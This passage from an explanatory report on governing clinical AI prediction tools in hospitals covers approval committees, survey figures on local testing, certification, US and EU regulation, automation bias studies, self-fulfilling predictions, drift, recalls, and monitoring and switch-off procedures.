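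A committee, which can be an existing one, considers the documents together with the hospital's own test results. The guidance suggests members from management, IT, legal compliance, patient safety, data privacy and the relevant clinical field, and representatives of staff and patients. It also recommends that somebody with technical expertise, "ideally in AI", lead the work. It doesn't mention a statistician, which is a serious omission because the committee's hardest job is to judge whether the evidence for a tool is any good.

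Finally, an approved tool needs an owner, a named person who has to act if something goes wrong. An invented approval record for a ward alert might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Deterioration score, version 3.1, supplied with the EHR |
| Decision it supports | Whether a nurse asks a doctor to see the patient within 30 minutes |
| Patients | Adults on general wards, except those in palliative care |
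| Risk tier | High, because a missed alert could delay urgent treatment |
| Vendor's evidence | Tests at four hospitals, none of them rural |
| Local evidence | Silent trial from March to May, with a statistician's report |
| Owner | Head of the rapid response team |
| Conditions | Two wards for three months, then a second decision |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new version, a new threshold or a new group of patients |

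Two large academic health systems have published their procedures for approving tools. Duke, whose university ran the chemotherapy trials, now requires teams to register their algorithms with a committee. A tool needs approval to move from development to silent evaluation, then to a study of its effectiveness, and then to general use. Stanford Health Care's procedure, published in 2024, includes an ethical review, a simulation of how useful the tool would be given the staff available, and a financial forecast. Of the first six tools that Stanford described assessing this way, two went on to planning and implementation, so the procedure does stop or delay some tools.

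### How many hospitals test their tools

The best national figures come from a survey of US hospitals that Chang and colleagues analysed in a September 2025 federal brief. In the 2024 round, 71% of hospitals used prediction models, and these hospitals were asked what share of their models had been evaluated using data from the hospital or its health system.

| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Any models | "Don't know" |
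|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 79% | 18% |

The first column is more informative than the third, which headlines tend to use, because a hospital that has tested only one of its ten models still counts towards the 82%. In the last column, hardly any hospitals admitted to testing nothing, but about one in five did not know whether anybody had checked their models for bias.

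An earlier study in Health Affairs reported much lower figures from the 2023 round of the same survey. It found that 61% of hospitals with prediction models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*. Chang and colleagues report 80% and 73% for that year. The figures probably differ because the Health Affairs study counted only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. By that standard, Chang and colleagues' 2023 figures are 63% and 44%. The remaining two-point difference in accuracy evaluation may come from how each team handled missing answers.

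About half of the hospitals outside the 61% had tested at least some of their models, though writers who quote the figure often imply that the other 39% had tested none. Testing became more thorough between 2023 and 2024. The share of hospitals that tested any models for accuracy barely changed, but the share that tested all or most of them rose from 63% to 71%. The share that tested all or most of them for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

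All of these figures are self-reported. The survey had no questions about how many patients a test covered, whether the tool passed, or what happened if it failed. A hospital could also answer yes because another hospital in its system had done the testing. Testing elsewhere is weak evidence that a tool works locally, given how much the performance of Epic's first sepsis model varied within a single network.

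Only 51% of hospitals responded. The analysts weighted the answers to adjust for characteristics such as size and ownership, but weighting cannot correct for hospitals that did not respond because they had little to report. If only 60% of the non-responding hospitals with models had tested any of them, the share among all hospitals with models would be about 71% instead of 82%.

The survey also asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating models. Sixty-six percent named a committee or task force for prediction models, 60% named department leaders, 56% a committee for clinical decision support in general, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model separately. The comparison works only if each group knows which check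 it is responsible for. Otherwise each group may assume another has done the check, so a tool needs a single named owner.

Newer data cover use but not testing. Richwine and colleagues found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes. The 69% does not mean that use has fallen since 2024, because the new survey also counted tools outside the EHR and treated "don't know" as no. Generative AI has spread quickly, since only 32% of hospitals had it in their EHR in 2024. Committees set up to review risk scores now also have to judge note-writing software, for which sensitivity and specificity are not obvious measures. Hospitals that evaluated AI most thoroughly tended to adopt generative AI more cautiously, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

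### The gap between hospitals

Among hospitals that use prediction models, those with fewer resources test them less. This table shows the share of these hospitals that tested all or most of their models in 2024.

| Hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a larger system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
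| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Other EHR vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| Market-leading EHR vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |

Belonging to a hospital system seems to matter much more than size. A small hospital in a large system can rely on the system's analysts, while an independent hospital has to find its own. The gap widened between 2023 and 2024, as the share of hospitals that tested most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. These are unadjusted comparisons, however, and independent hospitals also differ from the rest in ownership, location and choice of EHR.

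Independent hospitals are less likely than hospitals in systems to use prediction models at all (37% against 86%). Multiplying the figures shows that about 22% of all independent hospitals, and about 21% of all system hospitals, use models without reporting that they have tested most of them for accuracy. A patient is therefore about as likely to be in a hospital with largely untested models in either group, though system hospitals usually have the means to test them.

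Paige Nong, who led the Health Affairs study, says that well-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients, while rural and other poorly funded hospitals buy products that may suit a very different population. Poorly funded hospitals therefore have the most need to test these products on their own patients, but they are also the least able to do so.

### Joint Commission certification

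CHAI followed the September 2025 guidance with detailed playbooks in May 2026. More than 100 health care organisations contributed to them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The playbooks set out basic controls in eight areas, including a hospital's AI policy, its staff and budget for AI governance, risk assessment, and dealings with vendors.

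In June, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. It covers five areas:

- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring and validating the tools' safety and performance
- openness with patients and training for staff

Reviewers may, for example, look for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, or a plan for finding and correcting bias (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026).

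The Joint Commission certifies the organisation and does not validate or certify individual tools. A certified hospital should have a process for detecting a sepsis alert that doesn't work, but its certificate is not evidence that the alert works. Vendors may be tempted to imply otherwise by advertising that certified hospitals use their products.

Little is known about uptake so far. Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, announced in July 2026 that it was the first in the country to earn the certificate (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). No study has yet compared certified hospitals with others, so it is unknown whether certification makes patients safer.

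The most detailed criticism, *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, appeared before the certification. They welcome the September 2025 guidance as a framework but doubt that many hospitals can follow it. Continuous monitoring needs staff and money, and most US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. They also find some of the wording too vague to apply. Hospitals should tell patients about AI "when appropriate" and obtain consent "where and when relevant", but it is unclear whether, for instance, every radiology report must mention the software used.

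The guidance could have legal consequences even though the Joint Commission had not made it a condition of accreditation. Courts judge hospitals and doctors by what is reasonable, and may look to guidance from respected organisations to decide what that is. A doctor could use the guidance to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job. A court might then find a small hospital at fault for not doing checks it couldn't afford, though it could take the hospital's resources into account.

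Palmieri and colleagues also object that thousands of hospitals would each have to investigate the same products. Hospitals don't re-examine every doctor from scratch, because state agencies license them. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories that would vet algorithms for everyone. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that a coalition with so many industry members would entrench the dominant vendors.

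Central vetting could save work, because one competent team could check a product for data leakage, an unsuitable outcome or badly calibrated risks, and publish the result. But performance varies between hospitals, so the team could not tell a hospital which threshold to use or how many false alerts its nurses would get. Small hospitals would benefit most if a central team examined the model and they only had to count their own alerts.

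### US rules on decision-support software

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which means the FDA doesn't review it. The agency sets out how it interprets the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four conditions:

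1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical knowledge.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

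The fourth condition causes the most difficulty for prediction models. In the FDA's view, software intended for time-critical decisions may not meet it, since a clinician in a hurry can't review the reasoning. However, the agency has not defined when a decision is time-critical, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. These simplified examples show how the conditions might apply:

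| Tool | Probable position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that reads chest X-rays | Device | It analyses images |
| Alert that calls a nurse to a patient immediately | Device | Staff have no time to review the basis for it |
| List of drugs that guidelines recommend, with reasons | Not a device | The doctor can check the reasons |
| Risk score for planning follow-up after discharge | Unclear | It depends on whether the doctor can see what produced the score |
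| Symptom checker for patients | Exclusion doesn't apply | The exclusion covers only software for health professionals |

Not every tool that counts as a device gets close scrutiny. Palmieri and colleagues write that the FDA has chosen to focus enforcement on AI that works without a doctor's involvement, and that the agency would need a much larger budget to cover all AI in health care.

### The end of the US model cards

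Hospitals are about to lose one of their main sources of information on models that come with an EHR. Since January 2025, federally certified EHR software has had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool it offers, including who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. People often call this information a model card. Developers also have to manage the tools' risks.

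A new rule, HTI-5, removes both requirements. The Department of Health and Human Services published it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The proposed version would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, as ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* explains. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the model card requirement, as proposed.

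Nonalgorithmic summarises the government's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, the paperwork discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

A large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards mainly serve the people who choose, buy and oversee tools. Few doctors probably read the cards at the bedside, but a committee could use one to question a vendor before approval and later to compare the tool's performance with the vendor's promises. The FDA's device review is a poor substitute for the cards because it does not cover many of the tools inside an EHR.

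Until 28 December, a hospital can still save the cards for every tool it runs, and it would be wise to do so. After that, it can write the 31 items into its purchase contracts and require new answers with each update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large health system has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a hospital with 25 beds may not, so the change is likely to widen the gap between them.

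### European rules

The European Union treats most software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, and an independent body usually has to assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI in such devices as high-risk, which adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest, so hospitals need to check which date applies.

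The EU's medical device regulation also has explicit rules for devices that a hospital makes for itself. A hospital can use its own software without an independent assessment if it meets several conditions. It must have a quality management system, document the device's design, publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its use. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and it can't pass the software on to another organisation. Because no independent body assesses these devices, they probably don't count as high-risk under the part of the AI Act that covers medical devices.

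### Tools that hospitals build themselves

In Richwine and colleagues' survey, 55% of hospitals with predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, though many may have done so by modifying a commercial product.

In the US, models that hospitals build for themselves can easily escape outside review. Whether software is a device depends on its purpose, so a hospital doesn't avoid the FDA's rules just by writing the software itself. But the agency relies on manufacturers to apply for permission to sell a product, and nobody applies for a tool used only in the hospital that built it. US rules also exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice. It is much less clear whether this exemption covers a model that one doctor wrote and hundreds of colleagues use. The model-card requirement applied to developers of certified software, so it did not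 help with home-built models even before HTI-5.

When a hospital retrains a vendor's model on its own patients' data, as many have done with version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, it in effect becomes one of the model's developers. The vendor's published results no longer apply to the model the hospital uses.

For home-built tools, the hospital's own committee may therefore be the only check. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance covers internally developed tools, but a committee can't review a tool it hasn't heard of, and a clinician who makes an app in an afternoon may not think it needs approval. Hospitals can ask every department once a year which scores, spreadsheets and apps it uses in patient care. IT staff can also refuse to connect a tool to patient records until it is listed in the inventory with a named owner. This requirement would miss a calculator that doctors fill in by hand, but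 it would catch most of the tools that could affect many patients at once.

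## Reading a tool's output and monitoring it in daily care

Most nurses and doctors who use an approved tool had no part in testing it. They may misread an accurate score or follow wrong advice, and a tool that worked well at first may get worse without anyone noticing. Some tools can harm patients while their measured performance improves.

### Misreading test results and risk scores

Many people can't work out what a positive result means, even with all the necessary numbers. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 167 medical students and 162 psychology students a problem about a virus that infects 10 people in 1,000. A test detects 8 of the 10 infected people and wrongly flags 95 of the 990 others, so 8 of the 103 people with a positive result are infected, or about 8%. Of the students, 36%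 got this right. The most common mistake was to answer with the sensitivity, 8 out of 10, which overstates the chance of infection about tenfold. When the problem used odds instead of counts of people, 22% got it right.

Experience doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (Parisien, Drost and colleagues, 2026), 142 surgeons, most with over 15 years in practice, answered questions about invented cases. In one case, a patient who was unlikely to have a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, had a CT scan that was positive for the fracture. Only 11% of the surgeons gave enough weight to the low initial probability. They did much better on some other cases, so they could reason about probability but didn't do it consistently.

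Doctors may estimate the probability of disease more accurately after seeing the real figures. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis* describes interviews with 25 doctors about a rare type of pneumonia. They overestimated its probability after a positive laboratory test by about 22 percentage points, and the experts among them overestimated it too. After the researchers presented their data, the doctors underestimated it by about 3 points. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests that some doctors who give a high figure may be including the harm of missing the disease rather than misjudging its probability, so "50%" might mean "likely enough to treat".

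The wording of a prediction also matters. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 US oncologists to estimate how long three invented lung cancer patients would live. Before the oncologists saw a prediction, their estimates were within a third of the reference answer 55% of the time. A predicted range in months raised this by 27 percentage points. A comparison with the doctor's other patients, such as "poor prognosis", raised it by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. The range was centred on the reference answer, so the doctors could improve just by copying it. Their recommendations on palliative care and end-of-life planning hardly changed.

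A hospital could therefore show a count from its own test beside each alert, such as "Of 100 patients on this ward with this alert, about 30 had the condition". The count should come from the department where the tool is used, because the share of false alerts depends on the patients. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that 40% to 50% of alerts for brain bleeds are false among unselected emergency patients. The alerts are right more often in groups where over a third of patients have a bleed.

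Staff also need to know when a score doesn't suit a patient. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* gives the example of high blood pressure, a normal response to the injury in the first day or two after some strokes. Repeated alerts could lead staff to lower it too quickly. Nurses in that study had been trained on their hospital's warning score but complained that nobody there seemed to understand how it worked.

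### How wrong advice affects diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

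| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so these figures don't describe any real product. A real product should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but radiologists might then trust it more and check it less.

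In a larger experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanations, according to The Hospitalist. Each participant judged nine written cases of patients with acute breathing problems. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI and about 76% with sound predictions. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy to 61.7%. Two-thirds of the participants hadn't known AI could be biased in this way.

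A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

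The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so the difference on the cases with flawed advice may have been about twice as large. Every doctor had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the training didn't prevent the problem, but it can't show whether the training helped.

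### Explanations and sources

Explanations of a tool's reasoning did little to help clinicians catch its mistakes in the JAMA experiment, though many people hope they will. They raised accuracy under biased advice only from 61.7% to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet some of them showed that the model was using irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Explanations also added little in an experiment summarised by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and highlighting the parts of the image that the AI had relied on brought it to 88.5%.

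The format of an AI tool's advice may affect how much it helps clinicians. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work on 20 cases without AI or with advice in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A list of five possible diagnoses brought no clear benefit, and radiologists who saw one followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for the other formats.

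But the AI system was also right more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%) or listed possible answers with the likeliest first (65%). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Better answers may therefore explain much of the improvement.

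Links to published sources can mislead too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

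In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI system was wrong. When no source seemed to support the wrong answer, doctors kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. When a source did seem to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the convincing sources at random, so part of the gap may exist because the questions with those sources were harder. All the doctors had recorded an answer before seeing the AI system's, but that precaution alone wasn't enough to protect them.

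Ignoring good advice also harms patients. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition that can lead to cancer of the gullet, doctors disregarded correct AI suggestions and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Telling staff to doubt everything is therefore a poor solution. They need to know where each tool tends to fail, and to check its advice against something other than its own explanation, such as the scan or the original source.

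### Predictions that make themselves come true

A prediction can change the results that doctors see and are supposed to learn from. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 doctors treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had supposedly labelled as highly or poorly responsive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

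The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled responsive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 "responsive" patients would recover but only 14 of the 30 "unresponsive" ones, so the label would seem to be right. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for patients labelled responsive and 51 for the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both. They could have found the error by comparing recovery rates between the two labels separately for treated and untreated patients.

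van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show mathematically how the same thing can happen with a real prediction model. Their example is radiotherapy that relieves symptoms in people with advanced cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it stops treating those whom a model expects to die soonest. People with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, but their tumours also respond best to radiotherapy.

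Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and it used to give everybody radiotherapy. The treatment made no difference to survival in the slow group but doubled it in the fast group. The model correctly learns from old records that 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%.

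| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours, alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 120 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When the hospital uses the model, twenty more people die, but the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one survivor and one person who died, that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Before the hospital used the model, 60% of survivors had slow tumours and 60% of those who died had fast ones, so the model ranked 36% of pairs correctly (0.6 × 0.6). In another 48%, both people had the same kind of tumour and the model tied, which gives an AUROC of 0.60 (0.36 + 0.48/2). With the model in use, 75% of survivors have slow tumours and 67% of those who die have fast ones. The model now ranks half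 of the pairs correctly and ties on 42%, which gives 0.71. The AUROC rises because the hospital withholds an effective treatment from patients who were already doing badly, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

A helpful model can look as if it is failing. Suppose an alert marks 100 of 200 patients as high risk. Without extra care, 40 of the marked patients and 10 of the unmarked patients would die. If the extra care halves deaths among the marked patients, total deaths fall from 50 to 30, but the AUROC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would switch off this model and keep a harmful one with a higher AUROC.

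Checking calibration would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survive. But the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent patients. The retrained model would predict 20%, which would match the outcomes and seem to justify withholding the treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it comes into use, using it hasn't changed the outcome it predicts, so good calibration is less reassuring than it seems. If 40% of the fast group still survive, for example, then either doctors are still treating those patients or stopping the treatment made no difference to their survival. Using the model could still have done some good, such as sparing patients the side effects of a useless treatment, but survival figures wouldn't show that.

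These results apply to a simplified situation in which doctors used to treat all patients alike, the model adds one yes-or-no fact about each patient, and the mix of patients stays the same. They prove that the danger exists but don't show how common it is. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers can see the predictions, then comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced gives weaker evidence, because staffing, treatments and other policies may have changed at the same time.

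### Drift after changes in patients, coding or equipment

A model's predictions can also become less accurate because the hospital changes, even though the program runs exactly as before. This problem is known as drift or dataset shift. A new cancer unit may bring in patients unlike those in the training data. If the hospital adopts a new code for kidney disease, a model that relies on the old code will process every new kidney patient as if they didn't have the disease. A new laboratory machine may give slightly higher readings and push patients over the alert threshold.

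The algorithm for diabetic eye disease did badly in northern India partly because of the clinics' cameras, which photograph the eye without drops to widen the pupil. Mirugwe reports that its specificity there was as low as 14%, a level at which 86 of every 100 people without the disease would get a false alarm. In this case the algorithm had moved to new places, but a hospital already using it could have the same problem as soon as it replaced its cameras.

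A model's performance doesn't always drift. In a silent trial of its sepsis model, Mass General Brigham found no decline in performance between March and August 2024. A hospital should recheck a model at regular intervals and after any change in its patients, codes or equipment.

### Recalls of authorised devices

Some faults appear soon after a device reaches the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA with its recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 79 recalls (43%) came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls, and delayed or lost functions for 44. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved.

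The 43% is a share of recalls, and only about 3% of devices had a recall in their first year. Many devices were too new to have had a late recall, which inflates the share of early ones. But Lee and colleagues say that share was about double the share for comparable medical devices.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall as those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In a separate study, Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one, but the link between missing clinical evidence and recalls was uncertain after they accounted for other differences.

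Hospitals can't rely on public databases for warnings about faulty tools. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching problem report in either the US database or the European safety notices they searched. Many tools inside an electronic health record aren't regulated as devices, so they may never appear in FDA recall records, and the hospital has to find their faults itself.

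### What to log and whom to compare

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that monitoring should focus on changes in treatment and patient outcomes, but they leave the details of a safe procedure to future research. A hospital could start with the following steps, which nobody has tested as a package:

1. Start logging before staff see any output, ideally during the silent trial, so that there is something to compare with later.
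2. For every prediction, save the time, the patient, the software version, the threshold, the inputs (including missing ones) and the score. Record who saw an alert, what they did and when.
3. Record the treatment and outcome of every patient the model scored, not only those it flagged. Otherwise nobody will see the patients it missed or those who lost a treatment because of a low score.
4. Each day, have the software count alerts and missing inputs. If a hospital normally gets 20 alerts a day, chance alone will rarely take the count below about 7 or above about 33. Too few alerts can be as serious as too many, as the missed Down's syndrome risks in Sheffield showed.
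5. Each month, have a doctor and a nurse read a random sample of records from flagged and unflagged patients. If 30% of alerts are normally right, a sample of 100 alerts will usually contain between 21 and 39 correct ones, so a month with 25 is no reason for alarm.
6. Every three months, have a statistician compare treatment and outcomes in groups chosen in advance, such as older patients or those with the worst predictions. If possible, the hospital should introduce the tool on randomly chosen wards first and use the remaining wards for comparison.

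The tool's named owner should review the daily counts and send the monthly and quarterly results to the committee that approved the tool. If the AUROC falls, the owner should first check whether the inputs have changed, then whether flagged patients are getting more treatment and doing better. The owner should know the cause before having the tool retrained.

### When to switch the tool off

The hospital should agree on the conditions for switching a tool off before anyone depends on it. The numbers here are only examples.

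| What the hospital finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Scores attached to the wrong patients, or an input in the wrong unit | Switches the tool off immediately |
| A new version or threshold that nobody has tested locally | Switches it off until a test is complete |
| No usable score for more than 5% of patients on two days running | Switches it off on the affected wards |
| Alert counts outside the normal range for three days | Investigates within a day, and switches it off if the cause is still unknown after a week |
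| Fewer correct alerts than the agreed minimum in a sample of 100 | Repeats the sample, and switches it off if the result is the same |
| Less treatment and worse outcomes among patients with poor predictions | Immediately stops using the score to withhold treatment, and investigates |
| A lower AUROC, but better outcomes among flagged patients | Keeps the tool on and investigates |

There should always be someone on duty with the authority and the technical means to switch the tool off. Staff also need a fallback, such as the previous warning score, and should practise using it. After a serious fault, the hospital has to identify the patients affected and review their care, as British GPs had to do after the QRISK2 error. It should repeat the local test before switching the tool back on.

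### How staff report faults

A nurse or doctor who sees the output every day is the person most likely to notice a fault, but may not be able to explain it. A fault report should therefore require only the patient, the time and a sentence such as "This score seems too low". Staff should be able to file it from the screen that shows the score, or by telephone if the system is down.

The hospital can number every report, reply within a working day and have somebody other than the tool's maintainer decide when to close it, so that warnings don't go unlogged, as they did in Sheffield. If two wards report the same problem, the hospital should check the inputs and the program, even if each report has an innocent explanation.

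The hospital should also tell the vendor, because the tool may have the same fault at other hospitals. If the tool is a medical device in the US, staff can also report the problem to the FDA's public database. Reporting is mandatory for manufacturers but voluntary for health professionals.
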